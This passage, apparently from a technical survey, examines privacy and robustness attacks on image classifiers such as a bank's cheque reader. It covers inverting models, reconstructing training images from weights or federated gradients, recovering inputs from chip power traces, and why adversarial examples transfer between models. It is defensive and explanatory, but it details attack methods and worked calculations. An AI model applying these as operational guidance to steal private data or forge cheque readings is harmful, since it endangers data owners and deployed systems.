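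A stolen architecture contributes little to reconstructing training records or live inputs. An attacker who has usable weights generally has the architecture as well. An attacker with only the architecture could train it on other people's photographs, but inverting that model would produce images typical of the attacker's own data. Training it on the target model's answers would add some information about the private classes, but the copy doesn't need the target's architecture for that.

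An owner can make inversion harder by returning only the most likely class, which hides the small changes in score that guide the attacker's search. Differential privacy is less suitable because it limits how much any single record can influence the model. The average of a class with thousands of people barely depends on any one of them, so a model can be differentially private and still reveal what a typical member looks like.

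### Training records from the weights

An attacker who has the weights can sometimes recover training records. Reconstruction uses the same equation as the ImpMIA membership attack, in which the weights are a weighted sum of gradients from the training records, but the attacker must find the records as well as the coefficients. The attacker starts with random images and coefficients, calculates the weighted sum, and adjusts both until the sum is close to the real weights. If the search succeeds, the final images are reconstructed training records.

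Golbari and colleagues summarise what attacks that reconstruct training records could do by early 2026. Haim and colleagues (2022) recovered dozens of nearly pixel-perfect training images from networks that sort inputs into two classes. Buzaglo and colleagues (2023) extended the method to networks with more classes, and Oz and colleagues (2024) extended it to networks built on top of an existing one. All three attacks worked only with training sets of up to a few thousand records, and mostly with simple stacks of fully connected layers.

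Counting unknowns suggests why. Each training image for the cheque reader adds 785 unknowns, 784 pixels and one coefficient. The network's 13,610 weights and offsets give 13,610 equations, enough to determine about 17 images. A fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units and one output has about 1.79 million weights and offsets, enough for about 2,300 images of this size. These figures are only a rough guide. The attacker can discard solutions that don't look like digits, and records with a coefficient of zero drop out of the equation, which reduces the number of unknowns but also means the attacker can't recover those records this way. In theory, only the records closest to the border between classes are recoverable.

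Membership inference works with larger training sets because an attacker who already has the candidate images needs to find one number per image instead of 785. Golbari and colleagues could therefore attack networks trained on 25,000 images.

As with ImpMIA, the architecture is useless without the target's own weights. An attacker who has those weights in usable form already knows most of the architecture, so it makes little sense here to ask how much stealing it would add.

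Early stopping may weaken the attack, because the theory assumes very long training. Differential privacy gives a firmer limit, though it usually lowers accuracy. A given ε protects better against reconstruction than against membership inference. Suppose an attacker without the model has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a record exactly. With a negligible δ and ε = 8, which gave no useful limit on membership inference, access to the model can raise that chance to at most about 0.3%.

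### Training records from shared gradients

In federated learning, several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Suppose several banks train a cheque reader this way. A coordinator sends each bank the architecture and the current weights. Each bank calculates a gradient from its own cheques and sends it back, and the coordinator uses the gradients to update the weights. The cheques never leave the banks, but gradient inversion can recover them from the gradients.

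For a single unit, the recovery is exact. Suppose the unit receives four pixels with values (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0), and has weights (1, 2, −1, 3) and an offset of 0.1. Its output is

0.2 + 1.8 − 0.5 + 0 + 0.1 = 1.6

If the correct output is 1, the squared error is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. The error changes with the output at a rate of 2 × (1.6 − 1) = 1.2. Since each pixel multiplies one weight, the gradient for that weight is 1.2 times the pixel. Nothing multiplies the offset, so its gradient is just 1.2. Dividing the weight gradients by the offset gradient gives the pixels:

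| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.24 | 1.08 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Gradient ÷ 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | – |

The attacker used neither the weights nor the correct output. They only had to know which of the five numbers belonged to the offset, and the architecture specifies this. With five numbers they could try every possibility, but the layout would be much more useful to someone who intercepted 13,610 unlabelled numbers from the cheque reader. The coordinator and the other banks already have the architecture because they need it for training, so only an outsider who obtained the gradients without the model would benefit from stealing it.

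In the cheque reader, the same division works on the last layer and gives the 1,352 numbers that entered it. The attacker still has to find the 784 pixels that produced those numbers, which requires the weights of the eight filters. A more general method works for deeper networks. The attacker picks a trial image and label, calculates the gradient they produce, and adjusts both until that gradient matches the one the bank sent. This method requires the weights as well as the architecture, and the coordinator has both.

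Combining records makes the attack harder. Suppose the bank adds the gradient from a second patch, (0.8, 0.1, 0.5, 1), for which the error changes with the output at a rate of 0.4. The weight gradients become (0.56, 1.12, 0.80, 0.40) and the offset gradient becomes 1.6. Dividing the weight gradients by the offset gradient now gives (0.35, 0.70, 0.50, 0.25), a mixture of three parts of the first patch to one part of the second. But larger batches don't always protect the records. If a ReLU unit is active for only one record in the batch, its gradients come from that record alone, and the same division recovers the record exactly.

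Banks can protect themselves with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of all the banks' gradients to the coordinator. They can also use DP-SGD, which shrinks long gradients to a fixed length and then adds noise. In the single-unit example, only the noise gives protection, because shrinking divides the weight and offset gradients by the same factor and leaves their ratios unchanged. Shrinking the first patch's gradient to length 1 gives (0.138, 0.621, 0.345, 0) for the weights and 0.690 for the offset. If the bank then adds (0.3, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4) to the weight gradients and −0.3 to the offset gradient, dividing the weight gradients by the offset gradient gives about (1.12, 1.08, 1.14, 1.03), which no longer shows the patch's pattern. This example uses one arbitrary draw of noise on one unit, so it doesn't show how much noise a real network would need.

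### Live inputs from physical traces

An attacker who can measure a chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions while it runs a network may be able to recover the input, because both depend partly on the numbers the chip handles. Most attacks target the first layer, because it works directly on the input image, one small patch at a time. Later layers handle mixtures of many pixels, which are harder to trace back to the image.

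An attacker who knows the first layer can work out which part of the image each measurement belongs to. Suppose a chip processes one patch at a time and an attacker obtains the twelve measurements 1, 9, 1, 1, 9, 1, 1, 9, 1, 1, 9, 1. In rows of three, the numbers form a vertical line, like the digit 1. In rows of four, they become 1 9 1 1, 9 1 1 9 and 1 1 9 1, and the line disappears. The image size, filter width, step and padding determine the right row length. For the cheque reader, the correct arrangement is 26 rows of 26 measurements. An attacker without this information could still try several row lengths and see which produces a readable digit.

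Wei and colleagues describe their 2018 attack as the first to recover inputs from the power consumption of a neural-network accelerator. They ran digit classifiers on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. The attacker knew the image size, the filter size and the numbers of input channels and filters, but not the weights.

In the simpler version, the attacker only monitors the chip's power use. When a filter moves across plain background, the numbers in the circuit hardly change, so the chip uses little power. The attacker marks these low-power positions as background, which leaves a silhouette of the digit. A separate classifier that correctly identified 99.2% of the original digits recognised 81.6% of the silhouettes when the attacked network's first layer had 3-by-3 filters and 64.6% when it had 5-by-5 filters. Larger filters made the strokes look thicker, so a 1 could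 resemble an 8.

In the stronger version, the attacker can first run their own images on the accelerator. With a 3-by-3 filter, each measurement depends on 12 pixels, because power consumption reflects the change from one patch to the next. Twelve pixels can take about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations of values, too many to test, so Wei and colleagues recorded the power measurements for patches from 300 digits with nine filters. To recover a new digit, they looked up patches with similar measurements and chose ones that agreed where they overlapped. The classifier recognised 89.8% of 200 recovered digits with 3-by-3 filters and 79% with 5-by-5 filters.

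This test was favourable because the digits are almost black and white and the recorded examples came from the same collection as the targets. Wei and colleagues also recovered a mammogram using patches recorded from digits. The shape of the breast was visible, but this was a single image.

Hong and colleagues suggested that their cache attack could supply the architecture that Wei and colleagues' attacker needs. But the two attacks can't easily be combined, because the cache attack observes software on a shared processor, while Wei and colleagues exploit a circuit common in specialised accelerators and say their method doesn't apply directly to GPUs. A power attack on an accelerator would be a better match. In *AI Attacks AI*, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay (2025) recovered details such as filter sizes from an open-source NVIDIA accelerator design with over 95% accuracy. They add that recovering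 inputs takes a significantly different strategy, so an attacker who can extract an architecture from a power trace can't necessarily extract the input image.

### When the attacker also has the weights

Some methods calculate individual pixel values, and these require the weights as well as the architecture. Suppose a chip's power consumption reveals how many 1s are in the binary form of each number it calculates. The chip multiplies an unknown pixel, between 0 and 7, by a weight of 1 and then by a weight of 3. If the first product has two 1s, the pixel is 3, 5 or 6. If the second has four, the pixel is 5, because 5 × 3 = 15 (1111 in binary) is the only remaining possible product with four 1s. An attacker who knew the architecture but not the weights would know that two multiplications took place, but couldn't tell which pixel values fitted the measurements.

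*CSI Neural Network* (2018), an early version of Batina and colleagues' study, describes this attacker as someone who knows the architecture and wants the inputs, such as patients' medical records. In *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel*, Liu, van Hoek and colleagues (2025) point out that the method also assumes the attacker knows the weights. They consider this unrealistic, because stealing weights from physical traces usually requires control over the inputs, and an attacker who controls the inputs doesn't need to recover them.

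Their objection is weaker for mass-produced devices. *Leaky Nets* (Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan, 2021) uses the example of a fitness tracker that classifies heart signals. The attacker feeds chosen inputs to the tracker to extract the model, then observes passively while the tracker processes a user's heartbeat. If every tracker of that type contains the same network, the attacker can buy one, extract its weights at home and use them against someone else's tracker.

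### Larger images and newer chips

An attacker doesn't always need physical access. *Remote Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in FPGAs* (Moini, Tian and colleagues, 2021) used a sensor circuit on the same chip as the target to recover input digits. The recovered digits had a correlation of up to 75% with the originals.

In *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026) applied this approach to colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Their attacker knows both the architecture and how the hardware runs the network. The same network can leak different information on different hardware. The attacker can recover a colour image if the chip processes the red, green and blue channels one after another, but only a greyscale image if it processes them together.

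Etim and colleagues coloured the greyscale reconstructions with software, which made them look more convincing but no more accurate. On a scale where 1 means identical to the original, the average similarity was 0.417 both before and after colouring. Shrinking the original photographs and enlarging them again, without any attack, gave 0.781, so the loss of resolution accounts for only part of the error. The reconstructions assume that power consumption varies with a pixel's brightness, an assumption Etim and colleagues call optimistic.

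Etim and colleagues consider it more realistic that power consumption follows the number of 1s in a pixel's binary value. The attacker then sees nine possible levels instead of 256, and similar shades can look very different. For example, a brightness of 127 has seven 1s, while 128 has only one. Even so, these levels preserve much of what a classifier needs. When the researchers converted 50,000 photographs to these levels in software, without measuring a chip, their best classifier identified the right class out of 1,000 for 74.2% of them.

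Real measurements gave much weaker results. The researchers tested nine photographs, and the most successful classifier identified four. Each of the six high-contrast photographs was identified by at least one classifier, but no classifier identified any of the three low-contrast ones. The researchers chose images with extreme contrast, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary photographs.

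They also made the attack easier in several ways. The chip ran only one filter of the first layer, at 25 MHz instead of the usual 100 to 300 MHz, with an artificially amplified signal and no other activity nearby. The attacker had to observe the same image more than once, and collecting the data took about 33 minutes per image. Amazon gives each of its cloud FPGAs to one customer at a time, so an attacker couldn't currently place a sensor next to the target there.

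Wilhelmstätter, Stark and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Power Side-Channel Attack on Analog Compute-in-Memory Macro*, attacked a different kind of chip, which multiplies numbers inside its memory to save energy. The chip handles the eight binary digits of the pixels in separate steps. At each step, the attacker estimates the share of pixels in the patch whose digit is 1. If a₀ is the estimate for the lowest digit and a₇ for the highest, the brightness is

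a₀ + 2a₁ + 4a₂ + … + 128a₇

With perfect estimates, the formula gives the average brightness of the patch. If half the pixels are 130 (10000010 in binary) and the rest are 0, then a₁ and a₇ are both 0.5 and the formula gives 65. The attacker therefore gets a slightly blurred image without knowing the weights. For one brain scan, the reconstruction's similarity to the original was 0.92 with perfect estimates and up to 0.71 with measurements from the chip. The attacker had to know the size of the chip's memory array and the order in which the chip processes the binary digits, both of which they could learn from a sample chip.

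Researchers have also recovered inputs from commercial chips, and have recovered audio as well as images. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues (2026) reconstructed images from the electromagnetic emissions of Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator, while it ran different architectures. Etim and colleagues report that Reibold, Meyers and Tahoori reconstructed audio from a network on an FPGA in 2026.

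### Attacks that don't require the architecture

An attacker can also train a model to interpret the traces without knowing how the network works. *PowerGAN*, a study led by Ziyu Wang and Wei Lu, uses this method to reconstruct inputs to chips that compute in memory. However, Wilhelmstätter and colleagues note that earlier attacks on such chips used simulated traces.

Liu and colleagues infer the class of an input image instead of recovering the image itself. They argue that the class alone is often sensitive, for instance if it reveals whether a patient has a disease. Their attacker records electromagnetic traces from a device similar to the target while it processes labelled images, then trains a classifier to predict the label from the trace. On a commercial FPGA accelerator with a confidential design, the classifier picked the correct class out of ten for 92.8% of digits and 89.4% of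 CIFAR-10 images when the accelerator ran a ResNet18. Against a small fully connected network, accuracy fell to 45.6% and 54.7%.

The highest reported accuracy is hard to interpret. On a Raspberry Pi running LeNet5, a small convolutional network, the attack identified the CIFAR-10 class 96.3% of the time, although LeNet5 itself classified only 72.4% of the images correctly. It would be surprising if a noisy trace of the network revealed the class so much more reliably than the network's own output. Something other than the image, such as a change in recording conditions between classes, might have helped the attack.

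The attacker doesn't have to know the architecture in this approach, but the recordings still depend on it. Liu and colleagues trained their attack model on 90% of the traces from each device and network and tested it on the rest, so the model could learn how that architecture and its weights affected the signal without being given either. An attacker with a similar phone would be in the same position only if the phone ran the same network.

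Wei and colleagues, Etim and colleagues and Wilhelmstätter and colleagues don't compare a known architecture with an unknown or wrong one, so we can't tell from their results how much knowing the architecture helps. It probably helps little when the first layer is a common design, because there are few plausible filter sizes and row lengths to try. Knowing the details of the hardware may matter more. Etim and colleagues expect their attack to work less well if the attacker doesn't know the hardware precisely, but they leave measuring this to future work.

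### Hiding the input from the trace

Wei and colleagues propose masking, in which the chip adds a random number to each pixel before the convolution and removes the effect afterwards, so it never multiplies the original pixels. Suppose a filter with weights (2, −1) processes the pixels (10, 4). The correct result is 16. If the chip adds the random numbers (7, 3), it processes (17, 7) and gets 27. The random numbers alone would give 2 × 7 − 3 = 11, and subtracting this from 27 leaves 16.

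They also suggest applying the filters in random order, so that an attacker can't tell which measurement belongs to which filter. This might not stop the silhouette attack, which needs only one filter and works about equally well with different ones. Wei and colleagues didn't test either defence.

Etim and colleagues did test a defence, which replaces each pixel value with another that has a different number of 1s. They limited how far the brightness could change, on the scale from 0 to 255. The table shows the accuracy on 50,000 photographs when both the target and the attacker use VGG-19. The attacker's figures assume perfect knowledge of the number of 1s in each pixel:

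| Largest change in brightness | Target's accuracy | Attacker's accuracy | Attacker's accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 72.4% | 63.6% | – |
| 30 | 28.5% | 60.6% | 57.4% |
| 60 | 2.9% | 60.4% | 57.2% |
| 90 | 2.4% | 52.9% | 54.7% |

The defence ruined the target's accuracy but barely affected the attacker's. The replacement rule changes the number of 1s by only one, but changes the brightness by almost the maximum allowed. Etim and colleagues calculate that a different rule with a limit of 30 would change the number of 1s by 3.5 on average and the brightness by only 15.6, but they haven't tested it. They recommend replacements that vary at random or depend on the image, because an attacker could retrain on images altered by any fixed rule.

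## Why adversarial examples made on one model fool another

An attacker doesn't need any of the bank's private data to make its cheque reader misread a digit. They could alter an image of a handwritten 3 so slightly that a person would still see a 3, but the network would output an 8. The attacker can search for such an image on a surrogate model, without contacting the bank, and hope that it also fools the bank's model. A stolen architecture might make the surrogate behave more like the bank's model. How much this helps depends on why images made on one model fool another.

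### What counts as a successful attack

Suppose the target classifies an image x correctly. An adversarial example is an image x′ that the target misclassifies, although x′ differs from x by no more than a set limit. Most researchers limit the change to each pixel, so that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i. Common values of ε are 8/255 and 16/255, which allow each pixel to change by 8 or 16 of the 255 steps between black and white. Other kinds of input need other limits. In its experiments on Android malware, *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) lets the attacker add up to 30 features to an app, such as permission requests, but not remove any, because a removal could break the malware.

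An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce the specific wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance. An attacker who wants to disrupt the bank's processing can use an untargeted attack, but turning $300 into $800 requires a targeted one.

In a white-box attack, the attacker calculates the target's gradients. In a query-based attack, they repeatedly submit altered images to the target and learn from its answers. A transfer attack needs neither the target's gradients nor its answers, because the attacker crafts the images on a surrogate model. Some methods combine these approaches. For example, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, train the surrogate on the target's answers and check each candidate image on the target.

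An attacker who can't query the target model can't test an image on it before using it. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites a finding by Katzir and Elovici that it is nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular example will transfer. Published success rates describe large batches of images, so an attacker with a single cheque can't be confident that it will fool the target.

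Fooling the surrogate is much easier than fooling the target. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, altered 1,000 photographs to fool a ResNet-50, with ε = 16/255, and tested them on that network and on others. The table shows the share of images that each network misclassified:

| Attack on the ResNet-50 | Same ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Vision transformer |
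|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Ten small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum and gradients from nearby images | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% |

Ten small steps fooled the ResNet-50 far more often than one large step, but they transferred less well, probably because the extra steps exploited details of that network's weights. Carrying over part of the earlier gradients (momentum) and using gradients from nearby images both smooth out such details. The first column comes from a white-box attack on the exact weights, so the drop from that column to the vision transformer doesn't isolate the effect of a different architecture.

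### A step along the surrogate's gradient

Write g for the gradient of the target's error with respect to the input, and δ for the attacker's change. For small changes,

increase in the target's error ≈ δ₁g₁ + δ₂g₂ + …

If each input can change by at most ε, an attacker does best by moving every input by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. A transfer attacker doesn't know the target's gradient g, so they have to use the signs of the surrogate's gradient. Moving an input this way increases the target's error if the two signs agree and reduces it if they disagree.

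Take a target with three inputs and weights (3, −2, 1). Its score for some input is 0.5 above the boundary between two classes, and the attacker wants to push it below. A white-box attacker lowers the first and third inputs by ε and raises the second by ε. The score changes by

−3ε − 2ε − ε = −6ε

so the attack needs ε above 0.5/6, or about 0.083.

Now suppose the attacker has only a surrogate with weights (2, −1, −1). The third sign is wrong, so the attacker raises the third input instead of lowering it. The target's score changes by

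−3ε − 2ε + ε = −4ε

and the attack needs ε above 0.125. The surrogate's weights are quite different from the target's, but the attacker only needs a limit 50% larger. With a surrogate whose signs are (−, −, −), the attacker would raise all three inputs. The target's score would then rise by 3ε − 2ε + ε = 2ε, so the attack would push it further from the boundary.

If the limit applies to the overall length of the change instead, the sizes of the surrogate's weights matter as well as their signs. Demontis and colleagues showed that the increase in the target's error is then approximately

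ε × (length of g) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, which gives the white-box result, and 0 when they are at right angles. For the weights (3, −2, 1) and (2, −1, −1), it is 7/√84, or about 0.76. The length of g depends only on the target, so some targets are easier to fool whichever surrogate the attacker uses.

Even weak agreement between the two models' gradients can be enough for images, because they contain so many numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Suppose that all entries of the target's gradient are the same size and the surrogate's gradient has the same sign in 55% of them. The step then has 10% of the white-box effect, because 55% of the changes help and 45% hurt. Random noise of the same size would typically have only about 0.3%.

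### Why smooth surrogates work better

An attacker can't measure how well a surrogate's gradients agree with the target's without seeing the target's, but can choose a type of surrogate whose gradients tend to agree with those of many targets. Demontis and colleagues trained strongly and weakly regularised versions of several kinds of classifier to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images. Surrogates whose gradients agreed better with the target's produced more successful examples, and examples from the strongly regularised surrogates transferred better on average. This was still true when they trained the surrogates on only a fifth of the images.

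A weakly regularised model fits chance patterns in its training sample, so its error has many small peaks that another model's error lacks. An attack that climbs the nearest peak may have no effect on the target. An attacker who crafts adversarial examples therefore has little reason to steal the target's regularisation strength, λ, because a large λ in the surrogate is more useful than a matching one.

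Adversarial training is another way to get a smoother surrogate. It means training the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, so that small changes to an image no longer alter the network's answers. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) compared six ResNet-50s that differed in how large these training changes were, using each as a surrogate against Swin, a type of vision transformer. Swin misclassified 41.2% of the images made on the ResNet-50 with ordinary training, and 88.4% of those made on the one trained with changes of up to half a brightness step. The figure then fell steadily as the training changes grew, to 44.4% for changes of up to eight steps.

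All six surrogates had the same architecture, so the difference came entirely from training. The later decline suggests that smoothness alone isn't enough. Jiang and Chen cite Zhang and colleagues' explanation that stronger adversarial training makes a surrogate smoother but its gradients less similar to the target's.

Experiments with random resizing suggest that noisy gradients limit transfer. Many attacks resize the image at random before each gradient calculation, which averages out noise but also biases the gradient's direction. Across four targets, resizing raised the average success rate of examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 from 44.0% to 58.6%. It lowered the rate from 76.0% to 65.7% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose gradients had little noise to remove. But resizing also made examples from one strongly trained network less successful, even though its gradients were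 as noisy as an ordinary network's.

The gradient explanation also works better for averages than for single images. Jiang and Chen tested whether gradient agreement predicted which images resizing would affect. Agreement at the original image had no predictive value in any of eight surrogate–target pairs. Agreement averaged over the attack's ten steps had some predictive value in all eight, but the typical correlation was only 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

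### Features that models share

Gradient agreement doesn't explain why separately trained models agree. In an early explanation, Goodfellow and colleagues suggested in 2015 that adversarial changes line up closely with a model's weights. According to *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Yanpei Liu and colleagues found in 2017 that this doesn't hold for models trained on ImageNet.

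*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) attributes this transfer to patterns in the training data. Suppose one pixel is slightly darker in 7s than in 1s in most collections of cheques. No person would notice, but a network would learn to use the pixel because it helps predict the digit. A second network trained on other cheques would learn the same thing, so an attacker who lightened that pixel in a 7 could fool both.

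For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) across images x is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A feature that is useful but not robust helps the model classify ordinary images but misleads it on adversarial ones.

To show that such features exist, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" altered each training image so that an ordinary network would assign it to another class, then labelled it as that class. A picture of a dog might look unchanged but carry the label "cat". The paper then trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. When the training labels were chosen at random, the new networks reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing.

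Visible features could have contributed a little to that result, so a second version of the experiment gave every image of a given class the same wrong label. A network that relied on visible features would then give wrong answers on the test. The trained network still reached 43.7% accuracy, so the faint changes must have contained real information about the classes.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on altered images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images. This suggests that an architecture affects transfer by influencing which features a network learns, though the evidence is a correlation across only five architectures. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't use such features and don't transfer, so shared features can't explain every adversarial example.

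The success of adversarially trained surrogates is harder to reconcile with this account. Adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile features, so one might expect examples made on it to work worse on ordinary networks that rely on those features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that robust and fragile features are entangled, in which case an attack on the robust features would also disturb the fragile ones.

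Another theory is that features might interfere with each other because networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. ResNet-18, for example, calculates 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers, so evidence for one class affects the scores of others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks on artificial data and found that networks trained on similar data developed similar patterns of interference. As these patterns became more alike, the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98%.

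In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that small networks with more superposition were easier to fool, but they didn't measure transfer in their experiments. They also point out that researchers still don't agree on why adversarial examples exist.

### Matching the architecture or the data

If shared features are the main reason for transfer, an attacker should match the target's training data first. A surrogate trained on similar images would work well even if its architecture differed from the target's, but having the right architecture would not make up for training on unrelated images. The superposition theory leads to much the same prediction.

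We can't tell from the gradient account whether architecture or data matters more. A matching architecture should help to the extent that it makes the gradients agree, but a smooth surrogate with a different architecture could still do better than a rough one with a matching architecture. There is some reason to expect architecture to matter, because different architectures can rely on different parts of the same image. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) shows a photograph of a snake that ResNet-18 and Swin classify the same way, although ResNet-18 relies mainly on the belly and Swin on the head and tail. Changes to the belly might therefore fool only ResNet-18.

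Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, tested these factors separately. They trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. For each factor, they compared transfer between detectors that shared it with transfer between detectors that didn't, holding the other factors fixed. Sharing any one of the three increased transfer.

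Architecture mattered most with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, but pretraining and training data mattered more with an attack that works on randomly rotated, shifted and noisy versions of the image. This may be because the random variations remove details specific to one architecture and leave features that come from the data. Mamede and colleagues didn't measure gradients or features, so their results can't confirm this. They also trained each combination only once.

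The way the target was trained can matter as well. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that examples can transfer poorly between two networks with the same architecture if only one of them had adversarial training. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, used four small networks as surrogates against eight larger ones and measured how accurate the targets remained:

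| Surrogate's training | Accuracy of ordinary targets | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarial | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Lower accuracy means better transfer. Adversarially trained surrogates did better against both kinds of target, within and across the two main families, convolutional networks and vision transformers.

This experiment and the one with six ResNet-50s both allowed changes of up to 16/255. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* warns that untargeted attacks with such a large limit may succeed simply by damaging the image. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore not come from shared gradients or features. Targeted attacks would be a better test, because damage alone would rarely make a network predict a class chosen in advance.

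### Why targeted attacks transfer less well

Suppose the bank's network scores an image of a 3 at 2.0 for "3", 1.5 for "8" and 1.4 for "5". The attacker wants the network to output an 8. On the bank's network, their altered image lowers the score for "3" by 0.5, raises "8" by 0.2 and raises "5" by 0.4. The new scores are 1.5, 1.7 and 1.8, so the network outputs a 5. The targeted attack has failed, though the same image would have succeeded as an untargeted attack.

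An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model assigns the image to any wrong class, so the surrogate only has to show roughly which changes make the image look less like a 3. A targeted attack also needs the surrogate to represent the chosen class accurately. In the simple networks that Stevinson and colleagues analysed, the best change for turning class j into class k depends on the difference between the two classes' weights, wₖ − wⱼ. If a surrogate represents "3" much as the target does but represents "8" differently, the change it gives for turning a 3 into an 8 will therefore be wrong for the target.

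Targeted attacks also tend to need more steps, which give the attacker more opportunity to exploit quirks of the surrogate. Wang and colleagues use 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones in their standard tests. A smoother surrogate can also help targeted attacks transfer. Jiang and Chen cite work by Springer and colleagues in which slight adversarial training improved targeted transfer.

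The distinction disappears for models with only two classes. A malware detector that misclassifies a malicious file can only label it harmless, which is what the attacker wants. The experiments on malware, deepfakes and pairs of digits therefore don't show how hard it would be to make a model with many classes give a particular wrong answer.

### Combining several surrogates

An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can use several surrogates and average their gradients. In the example with three inputs, suppose the attacker has three surrogates, each of which gets a different sign wrong. The target's weights are (3, −2, 1) as before:

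| Surrogate | Weights | Change in the target's score | Limit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1, −1) | −4ε | Above 0.125 |
| B | (1, 1, 2) | −2ε | Above 0.25 |
| C | (−1, −2, 2) | 0 | No limit is enough |
| Average of A, B and C | (0.67, −0.67, 1) | −6ε | Above 0.083 |

The average has all three signs right because the surrogates make different mistakes, so it works as well as a white-box attack. If all three had the third sign wrong, the average would too, so the attacker should choose surrogates from different families.

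*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes a surrogate's gradient as a mixture of a part that models share and a part specific to that surrogate. Averaging dilutes the specific parts. Suppose that each model's specific part is twice as long as the shared part, and that all these parts are at right angles to one another. With k surrogates, the cosine between their average gradient and the target's is

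1 / √(5 × (1 + 4/k))

This is 0.20 for one surrogate and 0.32 for four, but it can't exceed 0.45 however many the attacker adds, because surrogates can recover only the part they share with the target.

A stolen architecture could help with that remaining part. If the architecture accounted for half of the part specific to the target, measured by squared length, one surrogate with the right architecture would reach a cosine of 0.60, more than any number of surrogates with other architectures could reach. If it accounted for only 5%, that surrogate would reach 0.24, and four surrogates with other architectures would do better. These proportions are invented, and the real ones probably vary between models and attacks.

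The choice of surrogates still affects which targets the attack works on. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) reports that adding a stronger convolutional surrogate shifts success towards convolutional targets, and that adding a transformer shifts it towards transformers. An attacker who knows only the target's family could use that to choose surrogates. Each extra surrogate adds computation, because the attacker has to calculate its gradient at every step. Demontis and colleagues suggest using a single strongly regularised surrogate to get a similar benefit with less computation.

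## How much a matching architecture raises transfer in experiments

A stolen architecture helps an attacker only if it gives them a better surrogate than they could have built without it. In experiments, the average gain in attack success ranged from about 4 to 61 percentage points. Much of that variation comes from which alternative surrogate each study used for comparison.

### Attacking with an extracted architecture

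*DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest gain. The attacker has physical access to one computer with a GPU, and records which memory addresses the GPU uses and how long each operation takes. A model trained on random networks predicts the sequence of layers from this record, and the attacker estimates layer sizes from the volume of memory traffic.

The target was ResNet-18, which has 18 layers. The recovered layer sequence had an error rate of about 3%, but many combinations of layer sizes fitted the record. Hu and colleagues picked four at random and built a surrogate from each, so none of the four matched the target exactly. They then ran targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each of ten classes, and crafted every example on four surrogates at once:

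| Four surrogates | Targeted attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Mixed designs (SqueezeNet, Inception, AlexNet, DenseNet) | 14.6% |
| VGG networks | 18.1% |
| DenseNets | 25.5% |
| Other ResNets | 43.0% |
| Built from the extracted architecture | 75.9% |

The stolen architecture added 61 points for an attacker who would otherwise have used the mixed designs, but 33 for one who would have used other ResNets. ResNets are so widely used that many attackers would include one even without a leak. Hu and colleagues also tested random sets of four surrogates on one pair of classes. These sets succeeded 17% of the time on average and 34% at best, and every set that exceeded 20% contained a ResNet.

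The remaining 33 points may partly reflect depth. The other ResNets, with 34 to 152 layers, were all deeper than the target. An attacker who guessed "a small ResNet" might have closed some of the gap, but the experiment didn't test this. It also had only one target, so we can't tell whether less common architectures would give a similar result. Since the layer sizes were inexact, the result does suggest that an attacker can benefit from an imperfect copy of the layout.

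### Knowing only the family

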